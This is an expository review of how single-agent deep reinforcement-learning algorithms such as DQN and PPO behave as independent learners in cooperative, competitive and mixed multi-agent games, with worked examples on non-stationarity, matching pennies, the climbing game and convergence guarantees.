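# Emergent behaviour of single-agent deep reinforcement-learning algorithms in cooperative, competitive and mixed multi-agent settings

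## The algorithms, the games and the independent learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network, which lets it handle inputs as large as the image on a video-game screen. The field's standard algorithms, including DQN (deep Q-network) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), are single-agent algorithms, designed for one learner in an environment whose rules do not change. Researchers can still put several copies into the same environment and let each copy treat the others as part of its surroundings.

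Together, the copies often behave in ways that nobody programmed. For instance, two Pong players may learn to rally or to smash the ball past each other, depending on how the researcher awards points. Such results are usually called emergent behaviour. A workable definition is a regularity in agents' behaviour that the designer did not specify and that arises from their interaction while learning, although researchers disagree about whether the term should require more than that.

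### One agent in a fixed world

The standard model of the single-agent problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. By the Markov property, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The model also assumes a stationary environment, meaning that transition probabilities and rewards stay constant over time (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022, *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). Other learners break that assumption because their behaviour changes as they learn.

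A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions: for each state it gives a probability to each action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows $\pi$. The action value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in that state and then follows $\pi$. Subtracting $V$ from $Q$ gives the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

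In many games the agent does not observe the full state. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. To supply the missing information, researchers give the agent several recent frames or use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step.

### How DQN learns

DQN descends from Q-learning, an older method that keeps a table with one estimated value for every pair of state and action. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

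$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which combines the reward just received with the best value available from the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the fraction of this difference added to the old estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next value is 3, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The new estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$, so the table entry rises to $2 + 0.1 \times (3.7 - 2) = 2.17$. In a finite Markov decision process, the estimates converge to the values of the optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

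No table can hold an entry for every possible screen, so *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a network that takes in pixels and outputs one value per action.

1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with probability $\epsilon$ it takes a random one. In the Atari experiments $\epsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
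2. It stores the transition $(s,a,r,s')$ in a replay buffer, which held the most recent million frames.
3. It draws a small random batch from the buffer, 32 transitions in the Atari experiments.
4. It adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ by gradient descent to shrink the loss

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

The weights $\theta^-$ belong to a target network, a copy that the algorithm updates from $\theta$ only occasionally. Without it, every update to $\theta$ would also change the target value used to train the network. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the target network as a way to stabilise learning while the data keep changing.

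The replay buffer addresses a related problem with the training data. Successive frames are nearly identical, so learning from them in order is inefficient, and the agent's current policy determines what data it collects next. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, an agent whose best action is to move left gets most of its training data from the left-hand side, and if the best action switches to moving right, the data switch too. Sampling at random from a long history makes the training data more varied and less dependent on the current policy. This method assumes that old transitions still represent how the environment works, which is safe enough in a single-player Atari game.

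Using the same network design and settings on seven Atari games, DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three. However, the convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning does not extend to DQN. Combining a neural network with estimates built on other estimates and data from an older policy can make learning diverge even when the agent is alone. A failure in a multi-agent run is therefore not necessarily caused by the other agents.

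### How PPO learns

PPO works on the policy directly. It trains an actor, a network that outputs the probability of each action, and a critic, which estimates the value of the current state. The basic idea is older than PPO: make an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. The one-step surprise is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

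and the estimated advantage adds up later surprises with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

A $\lambda$ near 1 leans on the rewards that actually arrived, and a $\lambda$ near 0 leans on the critic.

Older policy-gradient methods use each batch of experience for a single update. Taking several updates from the same batch saves data but tends to wreck the policy, because the steps add up to a change far larger than the data can support. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, got around this by capping the benefit of each change. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of the action taken, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises

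$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ (unrelated to DQN's exploration rate) is typically 0.2. Take an action that had a probability of 0.5 and turned out well. Raising its probability to 0.6 improves the objective, and raising it further brings nothing. For an action that turned out badly, the gain stops once the probability has dropped to 0.4. If an earlier update moved the probability the wrong way, the minimum leaves the unclipped term in force and the correction still goes through.

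The objective has two more terms. One penalises the squared error of the critic's estimates. The other is the entropy bonus, which is largest when all actions are equally likely and keeps the actor from settling too early on one behaviour. Each round of training runs the current policy in several parallel copies of the environment for a fixed number of steps, estimates the advantages, and makes several passes over the batch. PPO keeps no replay buffer, so the next round collects a new batch.

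Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with three runs each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ scored 0.82. The best variant that penalised policy change instead of clipping scored 0.74. With neither safeguard, the score was −0.39, worse than a random policy, because of a very poor result on one task. The formula does not fully explain why PPO works as well as it does. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues cite work that found its gradient estimates poorly correlated with the true gradient.

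A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and A2C also appear constantly in this literature. In A3C, several workers each update a shared network asynchronously. A2C combines the workers' updates and applies them synchronously. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) showed in *A2C is a special case of PPO* that PPO reduces to A2C when it makes one pass over each whole batch and the other settings are matched. On a first pass the old and new policies are the same, so $\rho_t$ equals 1 and clipping has no effect. A3C is still a single-agent method despite its parallel workers, because each plays in its own copy of the game.

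### Several agents in one world

The Markov game extends the decision process to $N$ agents. Each agent $i$ has its own set of actions $A_i$ and reward function $R_i$. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions at that step. A matrix game is a game with a single state and a single round, such as one throw of rock-paper-scissors.

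Gronauer and Diepold (2021), in *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning*, sort these games by their reward functions:

- In a cooperative setting all agents receive the same reward, $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_N$. Two robots that score a point only when they lift a table together are an example.
- In a competitive setting the rewards sum to zero, which for two agents means $R_1 = -R_2$. Chess is the obvious case.
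- A mixed setting has no such restriction. Fishing boats on the same lake all lose if the stock collapses, yet each gains by taking more.

Many researchers apply these definitions loosely, calling a game cooperative when it only encourages teamwork, or competitive when the rewards do not quite sum to zero. Team games have features of both. In capture the flag, one team's gain can equal the other's loss, while teammates share the same goal. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues classify it as mixed, which seems right because an agent has to learn both to help its teammates and to oppose the other team.

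With several agents, how good a policy is depends on everyone else's. Write $\pi_i$ for agent $i$'s policy and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of the rest. A best response is a policy $\pi_i^*$ that does at least as well as any alternative against those particular others:

$$V_i^{\pi_i^*,\,\pi_{-i}}(s) \ge V_i^{\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi_i$$

If the other agents' policies never change, those agents are part of the environment, and the game becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. Single-agent algorithms are designed for this kind of problem, and here they search for a best response to the fixed policies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best response to an opponent who always plays rock is to always play paper.

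A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with equal probability. A game may have several equilibria, as when drivers can all keep left or all keep right. Some equilibria can be worse for every player than others. Suppose two hunters can each catch a hare alone or catch a deer together. If both hunt hares, neither gains by switching alone, even though both would prefer the deer.

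### Independent learners and their relatives

An independent learner is an agent that runs a single-agent algorithm among other agents and treats them as part of the environment. For example, two separate DQN networks that each control one paddle in Pong are independent learners. They are usually contrasted with joint-action learners, which observe the other agents' actions and learn the value of combinations of actions. Gronauer and Diepold trace this distinction to Claus and Boutilier in 1998. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that independent learning violates the assumptions of the algorithms it borrows and can fail when an opponent adapts, but that it scales well and often gives good results in practice.

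Several common arrangements stay close to this plain form. Under parameter sharing, one network learns from the experience of all agents, often with a label identifying the acting agent. Twenty identical warehouse robots could run on a single network and still behave differently, because each inputs its own view and label. In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. The classic example is TD-Gammon, which reached a superhuman level at backgammon this way some two decades before DQN.

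A centralised critic is a bigger step away from independent learning. It is a value estimator that receives every agent's information during training, while each actor still uses only its own observations. After training, the agents act without the critic. In robot football, the critic might receive the positions of all the players, while each player acts on images from its own camera. MADDPG, an algorithm by Lowe and colleagues, gives each agent such a critic to remove the instability that other learners cause.

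Parameter sharing and self-play change which agents' experience trains the network, but not the update rule. A centralised critic uses information that a single-agent algorithm does not have, so success with one is weaker evidence of how DQN or PPO would behave alone.

### Where this line of study comes from

The comparison between learners that ignore each other and learners that do not predates deep learning. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed hunters on a small grid with prey that moved at random. Each hunter ran tabular Q-learning, sensed the nearest prey within a limited field of view, and received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move. After learning, independent hunters caught prey much faster than hunters moving at random. Tan then examined what various kinds of cooperation would add.

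Pairs of hunters that used one common policy, an early form of parameter sharing, learned faster than independent pairs but levelled off at the same performance. So did pairs that swapped records of successful hunts. Sharing what they saw helped hunters with a wide field of view but slowed the training of short-sighted ones, which kept losing sight of the prey they were reporting.

When a capture required two hunters and there were two prey on the grid, each independent hunter learned to head straight for a prey. This worked only when both happened to pick the same one, and their performance never settled. Tan attributed this to the hunters being unable to tell a nearby partner from a distant one. Hunters that could also sense their partner's position had a much larger table of values and learned more slowly at first, but they soon overtook the independent ones. Tan wrote that "cooperative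 behavior can emerge from greedy learning hunters". Sensing the partner's position helped even with a single prey, when the hunters could not choose different targets.

However, the hunters that could sense each other still ran ordinary Q-learning, each for its own reward. By the later definition they would also count as independent learners, because each treated its partner as just another part of what it observed. Tan's experiment is therefore better evidence about what an agent needs to observe than about whether it needs a special multi-agent algorithm.

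Deep learning led to many such experiments, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues grouped under "analysis of emergent behaviors" in their survey, revised in 2019. This category covers work that evaluates existing deep reinforcement-learning algorithms in multi-agent settings and generally does not propose new ones. The other three categories are learning to communicate, learning to cooperate, and agents that model other agents. A study may belong to more than one category.

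The survey's table for the category has eight entries. Four apply well-known algorithms to games and report the resulting behaviour. Tampuu and colleagues trained DQN agents to play Pong, and Leibo and colleagues trained them on social dilemmas, in which individual gain conflicts with the common good. Bansal and colleagues had PPO agents compete in a physics simulator. Raghu and colleagues ran DQN, PPO and an advantage actor-critic method in attacker-defender games whose optimal strategy is known, to measure exactly how far the learners fell short of it. Two entries, by Lazaridou and colleagues and by Mordatch and Abbeel, concern the emergence of language. The remaining two propose new methods. Lerer and Peysakhovich built agents that can maintain cooperation in social dilemmas, and a different team led by Leibo extended self-play to whole populations.

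The line between unmodified and modified algorithms is blurry. Studies other than those last two entries also made changes. Mordatch and Abbeel introduced a new training model, and even Bansal and colleagues supplemented PPO with temporary rewards for basic skills and a pool of older opponents to train against. A reader who wants to know what an unmodified algorithm does has to check each study for such changes.

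The studies in this category address the descriptive question of what these learners do together, rather than the prescriptive question of what an agent ought to do or which learning rule its designer ought to give it. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, had already complained that the field was mixing up distinct research agendas. Their descriptive agenda concerned people and animals learning among others of their kind. Some recent work fits that agenda closely. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* uses simulated predators to test whether the complementary roles that some animals take in a hunt require sophisticated cognition, and finds that a relatively simple decision process can produce coordination that looks elaborate. Most of the studies in the survey's table, however, describe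 the artificial learners for their own sake.

The two questions can lead researchers to treat the same result differently. If independent PPO agents strip a shared pasture bare, a researcher looking for a good learning rule will treat this as a failed baseline and try to beat it. A researcher asking the descriptive question will treat it as the finding and try to learn which features of the game, the rewards or the training produced it.

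## What changes for an algorithm when other agents learn too

An independent learner in a Markov game faces a changing environment, even though the rules stay fixed during training, because the other agents keep changing their behaviour. As a result, learning may never settle, as in matching pennies. It may also settle on a poor outcome, as in a small cooperative game from 1998 where the learners miss the best result. These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one can worsen the other.

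### The environment that one agent faces

Let $P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$ be the probability that the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the others take the combination $a_{-i}$. At time $t$, agent $j$ picks action $a_j$ with probability $\pi_j^t(a_j\mid s)$. The agents choose separately once they have observed the state, so the probability of any combination is the product of the individual probabilities. Averaging over all combinations gives the transition rule that agent $i$ faces:

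$$P_i^t(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^t(a_j\mid s)$$

The same averaging gives the reward that agent $i$ can expect from each action. Both averages stay fixed as long as the other policies do. After the others update, the transition rule has moved by

$$P_i^{t+1}-P_i^t=\sum_{a_{-i}}P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\left[\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^{t+1}(a_j\mid s)-\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^t(a_j\mid s)\right]$$

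The bracket is non-zero whenever another agent's choices in that state have changed. The sum can still be zero, for instance if those choices don't affect the next state, but in general the effective rule changes with every update of another agent's policy. Researchers call this non-stationarity. One update changes the rule by at most the combined change in the other agents' action probabilities, so small policy updates change it slowly, though these changes can add up over thousands of updates.

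Suppose two robots stand at a heavy door that opens only if both push. Each robot earns 1 point if the door opens and loses half a point whenever it pushes. While its partner pushes 20 per cent of the time, a robot's expected reward for pushing is $0.2-0.5=-0.3$, so it does better to stand still. Once the partner pushes 90 per cent of the time, the same action in the same state has an expected reward of $+0.4$. The change in the partner's policy has changed the consequences of pushing. When a DQN agent learns alone, its training data also shifts as its policy changes, but each action keeps the same consequences.

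### What non-stationarity breaks

Q-learning's convergence guarantee assumes that every sample for a given state and action comes from the same distribution, so that a shrinking learning rate averages out the noise. If a partner's learning changes that distribution, a rate that shrinks early leaves the estimate near an outdated value, while a rate that stays high lets the estimate follow the partner but never converge. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, pointed out that Q-learning can still succeed if every agent's strategy eventually settles. That condition is somewhat circular, since each agent's strategy depends on whether the others have settled.

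DQN's replay buffer mixes experience from different versions of the partner. If half the stored pushes at the door date from when the partner pushed 20 per cent of the time and half from when it pushed 90 per cent, sampling evenly gives a success rate of 55 per cent and a value of 0.05 for pushing, which is wrong for both versions of the partner. A larger buffer gives more varied data but also keeps older experience. PPO avoids most of this problem because it discards each batch after use. Its batches still come from the other agents' previous policies, however, so when everyone updates at once, each agent has adapted to partners that have just changed.

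A shared team reward also makes it harder to tell which agent earned it. Suppose ten agents each contribute 0 or 1 to a team score, and nine of them currently do so at random. The nine agents' total has a standard deviation of 1.5, which is larger than the one-point difference the tenth agent can make. With a hundred agents, it is about 5. More data would average out this noise if the other agents kept their policies fixed. But if they are improving, the score rises whatever the tenth agent does, and an action it happened to try late in training can look good just because the others had improved by then.

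### Matching pennies: learning that never settles

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If players 1 and 2 show heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the only equilibrium is $p=q=\tfrac12$.

It helps to measure both probabilities from the equilibrium, with $x=p-\tfrac12$ and $y=q-\tfrac12$. Player 1's expected payoff is then $4xy$ and player 2's is $-4xy$. Player 1 gains by changing $x$ in the direction of $4y$, and player 2 by changing $y$ in the direction of $-4x$. If both take a gradient step at the same moment with learning rate $\alpha$, then

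$$x_{t+1}=x_t+4\alpha y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-4\alpha x_t$$

With infinitely small steps, the two movements leave $x^2+y^2$ unchanged and the players circle the equilibrium. With finite steps, squaring and adding the two equations gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+16\alpha^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

so the distance from the equilibrium grows at every step, however small $\alpha$ is. With $\alpha=0.05$ and a start at $p=0.7$, $q=0.5$, the calculation runs as follows:

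| Steps | $p$ | $q$ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 24 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

Player 1 begins by playing heads too often, so player 2 shifts towards tails. Player 1 follows, player 2 shifts back towards heads, and after 32 steps they have completed one cycle and are almost twice as far from equilibrium as when they began. On the 48th step, player 1's probability of heads would drop below zero, so the algorithm holds it at zero, the boundary of the allowed range. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that fixed-step gradient play in two-action games of this kind always reaches the boundary and stays there, unless it starts exactly at equilibrium.

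*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains the spiral geometrically. The gradient is tangent to the circle, so a finite step along it ends outside the circle. The paper also shows that if player 2 waits for player 1's new strategy before computing its own step, the spiral becomes a bounded cycle. In the example above, the distance then stays between 0.19 and 0.21 indefinitely, so the players still do not converge.

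Players' average payoffs can converge even when their strategies cycle. Singh, Kearns and Mansour, in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, studied all games with two players and two actions each. They found that with infinitely small steps, or finite steps that shrink on a suitable schedule, either the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or the average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. They also found that cycling cannot occur if both players receive the same payoff. The players in their analysis know the payoffs and see each other's action probabilities, which is much more information than a deep learner usually has.

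An average over training is also of limited use to a researcher who saves the networks at the end of a run. The saved policies are one point on the orbit, and a player that shows tails 95 per cent of the time is easy to beat even if it showed tails half the time on average during training. Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate*, made the strategies themselves converge with a rule called "Win or Learn Fast", in which each player learns slowly when winning and fast when losing.

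### The climbing game: settling on the wrong outcome

Claus and Boutilier looked at the opposite case, games in which two agents always receive the same payoff. Some of these are easy. When the agents earned 10 for picking matching actions and nothing otherwise, independent Q-learners coordinated within about fifty rounds, and each of the two solutions came up in about half the trials. The climbing game is harder. Agent A chooses a column, agent B chooses a row, and both receive the number where they meet:

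| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b_0$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| $b_1$ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| $b_2$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is $(a_0,b_0)$, which pays 11. Early in training, though, each agent explores almost at random, and its partner can only learn what an action pays on average. Against a partner that picks each action a third of the time, agent A's averages are

$$a_0:\ \frac{11-30+0}{3}=-6.3,\qquad a_1:\ \frac{-30+7+0}{3}=-7.7,\qquad a_2:\ \frac{0+6+5}{3}=3.7$$

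and agent B's are $-6.3$ for $b_0$, $-5.7$ for $b_1$ and $1.7$ for $b_2$. Each agent therefore moves to its safe action, and the pair starts out at $(a_2,b_2)$, with a payoff of 5.

They do not stay there. With A mostly playing $a_2$, agent B eventually discovers that $b_1$ pays 6, and once B has switched, A finds that $a_1$ pays 7. At $(a_1,b_1)$ neither can gain by changing alone, and in Claus and Boutilier's runs the agents remained at this point. To reach 11, both would have to switch together, and if only one switches, they receive −30. If B plays only $b_0$ and $b_1$, $a_0$ is A's best action only when B chooses $b_0$ more than 77 per cent of the time, which is far more often than occasional exploration would produce.

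This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as a preference for a worse equilibrium over the best one, because each agent's part in the worse equilibrium does better when paired with arbitrary actions by the partner. Non-stationarity does not cause it, since the averages above would be the same, and correct, if the partner acted randomly for ever.

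Letting the agents see each other's actions doesn't help much either. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners could learn that $(a_0,b_0)$ gives a reward of 11, but they still chose actions by expected reward given their partner's past behaviour, and they performed similarly to independent learners. How strongly agents favour the safe action also depends on the size of the penalty. In a related game, the reward is 10 for either of two good matches, 2 for a safe match, and a penalty $k$ when the agents choose actions from different good matches. The safe action has the highest average reward against a random partner whenever $k$ is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that agents were more likely to reach a good match as the penalty approached zero.

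An obvious fix is to judge each action by the best payoff it has produced. Wei and Luke call this a maximum-based learner, as opposed to an average-based one. It picks $a_0$ and $b_0$ in the climbing game, but it can overrate actions whose payoffs are random. Palmer (2019), in *Independent Learning Approaches*, used a version of the game in which the 7 becomes a coin toss between 14 and 0. The average is unchanged, but a maximum-based learner now prefers the 14 to the 11. Wei and Luke's lenient learner starts close to the maximum, so that low payoffs caused by a partner's early mistakes count for little, and gradually moves to the average.

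Unlike in single-agent learning, one agent's exploration can lead to penalties for another. In versions of the climbing game with mild penalties, Palmer found that plain Q-learners did better with low exploration and learning rates.

### Which guarantees survive

Some convergence results still hold when other agents learn, but only under narrow conditions. For repeated cooperative games with a single state, Claus and Boutilier stated a theorem that independent Q-learners almost surely converge to an equilibrium if exploration fades but never rules out any action. They supported it with an informal argument and doubted its practical value, because each move to a better combination of actions takes longer as exploration fades. The falling learning rate also makes old estimates harder to correct.

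Potential games extend the idea of a shared interest. In such a game there is one function $\Phi$ of everyone's policies, and whenever a single agent changes its policy, its own return changes by the same amount as $\Phi$:

$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

A game with identical rewards is a potential game, with the common return as $\Phi$. Agents that follow their own gradients are all ascending the same function, so they cannot cycle as they do in matching pennies. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved that independent policy gradient converges to Nash policies in Markov potential games. These games are hard to recognise from individual states, however. They showed that a Markov potential game can contain states in which the players' interests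 are directly opposed, and that a game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if every state on its own is a potential game.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, worked out how long convergence takes. With exact gradients, the number of iterations needed to get within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, with no explicit dependence on the number of states. If the agents must estimate gradients from samples and approximate their value functions, the bound on the number of samples grows as $1/\epsilon^5$, so making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 100,000. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) obtains finite-time convergence for a related method by adding an entropy bonus. Earlier proofs for that method in Markov potential games had to assume that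 the points where learning can stop are isolated.

All these results guarantee an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. The outcome with payoff 7 in the climbing game is a Nash equilibrium, so learners that stop there satisfy the theorems. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) also found that gradient learners avoid a substantial subset of local Nash equilibria, even in potential games.

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proves convergence in two-player zero-sum Markov games when one player learns much faster than the other. The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player is in effect improving its policy against a worst-case opponent, and the two no longer keep reacting to each other's policy changes. For an error of $\epsilon$, the slow learning rate is proportional to $\epsilon^{10.5}$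 and the fast one to $\epsilon^6$. At $\epsilon=0.1$ they differ by a factor of about 30,000, ignoring constants, although Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents.

The guarantee covers only the slow player, and it holds on average over the policies visited during training, so it does not ensure that the last policy is good. The players must also agree beforehand which of them will learn slowly. Two copies of the same algorithm with the same settings, the usual arrangement in experiments, do not meet this condition. Averaging the policies works in matrix games because the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. The payoff in a Markov game is not, so averaging does not provide a guarantee there when the learning rates are equal.

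In *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, Sayin and Cetiner (2021) combined Q-learning with fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour. They proved that this method converges even when the players learn at different rates, as long as the discount factor is below the product of the ratios of their step sizes. Equal rates always meet this condition. Ding and colleagues identified a class of independent policy-gradient methods that converges in both zero-sum and cooperative Markov games, even when the players don't know which kind they are in.

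Outside these families there is no general guarantee. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar (2019) examined games with continuous states and actions, linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a standard test case in control theory. Mazumdar generated many games in which the learners avoid the Nash equilibrium and cycle instead, even though the only points at which every player's gradient vanishes are Nash equilibria. Even the average over a cycle is not an equilibrium. Earlier impossibility results rule out unconditional convergence in general Markov games, but *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) proves local guarantees for learners that start near a suitable equilibrium. These learners converge fastest if the equilibrium policies are deterministic.

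Most of these proofs cover policies stored as tables or other simple functions, in games where every agent observes the full state. No theorem of this kind covers DQN, which can diverge even when it learns alone. The results are more useful for predicting where problems are likely. Persistent cycling is unsurprising in a competitive game with equal learning rates, but in a cooperative game it needs another explanation, such as the neural network, sampling noise or the replay buffer.

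### Exploration as a stabiliser

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied actor-critic learners with an entropy bonus, which PPO also has. Their analysis follows the logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities, $z=\log(p/(1-p))$ when there are only two actions. With time measured in units of the policy's learning rate, this preference changes as

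$$\frac{dz}{dt}=D(z)-\eta z$$

where $D$ is the difference in value between the two actions at the agents' current policies and $\eta$ is the weight on the entropy bonus. The first term strengthens whichever action is currently better. The second pulls the agent back towards indifference, more strongly the more one-sided its preference has become. Past advantages therefore fade over a time of about $1/\eta$.

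Geng and colleagues proved that, without the bonus, no equilibrium in which every action keeps a positive probability can attract all nearby policies. Learning then preserves a weighted volume in the space of policies, so a set of starting policies can stretch and fold but cannot shrink to such an equilibrium. With the bonus, an equilibrium is stable exactly when $\eta$ exceeds the rate at which the agents' reactions to each other amplify a small disturbance.

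In the matching pennies game above, those reactions rotate the players' preferences without amplifying them. With infinitely small steps, any positive $\eta$ then turns the circle into an inward spiral. Finite steps still push the preferences outwards, so for them to spiral inwards the learning rate on $z$ must also stay below $2\eta/(1+\eta^2)$, or about 0.2 when $\eta$ is 0.1.

Geng and colleagues used a two-state version of matching pennies, in which the player who wins on a match in one state wins on a mismatch in the other, and player 1 switches the state by showing heads. When the agents cared only about immediate rewards, their policies followed closed loops. With a discount factor of 0.95, the policies became chaotic, and starting probabilities that differed by 0.001 led to widely separated paths. Setting $\eta=0.1$ removed the chaos, and the policies converged to the equilibrium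 from all ten sampled starting points.

In a second game, mutual cooperation kept the environment rich, while any defection led to a poor state that gave no reward and had a 5 per cent chance of recovery at each step. With $\eta=0.5$, about half of the starting policies led to cooperation. With $\eta=1.5$, all interior starting policies did, because exploration kept agents from settling on defection. Larger values of $\eta$ also began to weaken the preference for cooperation.

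An entropy bonus changes the equilibrium as well as stabilising it. Agents settle on policies that choose each action in proportion to $\exp(Q/\eta)$, a softened version of the original game's solution. In matching pennies, the softened and original solutions are the same by symmetry. In the climbing game, a large $\eta$ would keep both agents acting nearly at random, which makes the safe actions look best. The theory also assumes tabular learning and a critic that learns much faster than the actor. In the simulations, the critic's learning rate was 100,000 times the actor's, far from normal practice in deep learning.

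### A map of success and failure with deep networks

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the effects of non-stationarity in an experiment with double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation by using one network to select the next action and another to evaluate it. Agents moved around a square grid towards a single goal. Each step reduced an agent's reward by 0.005, and reaching the goal added 1. The grid was 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells wide, and agents filled between 3 and 50 per cent of the cells. This gave 19 conditions with 2 to 288 agents, each run with 50 random seeds for up to 1,500 episodes.

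Yamaguchi recorded how often every agent reached the goal and how much the temporal-difference error varied during training. This error is the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, and Yamaguchi used its variance as a proxy for drift in $P_i^t$. On small, sparse grids, agents succeeded often and learning was stable. On large or crowded grids, agents jammed and almost never succeeded. In a fragile regime between these extremes, coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed. Yamaguchi compares the pattern to a phase transition, such as water freezing, and attributes it mainly to drift.

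The fall in success is clear, but the division into three regimes partly reflects the method. The thresholds for "high" success and "high" stability are the 60th percentiles of the 19 conditions, so about 40 per cent of conditions will pass each one whatever the results. The success measure also becomes stricter as teams grow, so success can drop steeply even if individual agents learn just as well. If each agent independently reached the goal 95 per cent of the time, a team of 2 would succeed in 90 per cent of episodes and a team of 144 in fewer than 0.1 per cent.

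The stopping rule may add to this, because episodes end once the total reward reaches 0.8 per agent. A team of two can reach that total only if both agents arrive, but a team of 100 can reach it while some agents are still on their way. If the evaluation used the same rule, some large teams were stopped before they could succeed.

Sixteen agents on a grid of side 16 converged smoothly, while the performance of 18 agents on a grid of side 24 repeatedly collapsed and recovered. The strictness of the measure cannot explain this difference, because the teams are almost the same size. But the larger grid's longer routes and rarer rewards might explain it, and those would make learning harder for a single agent too.

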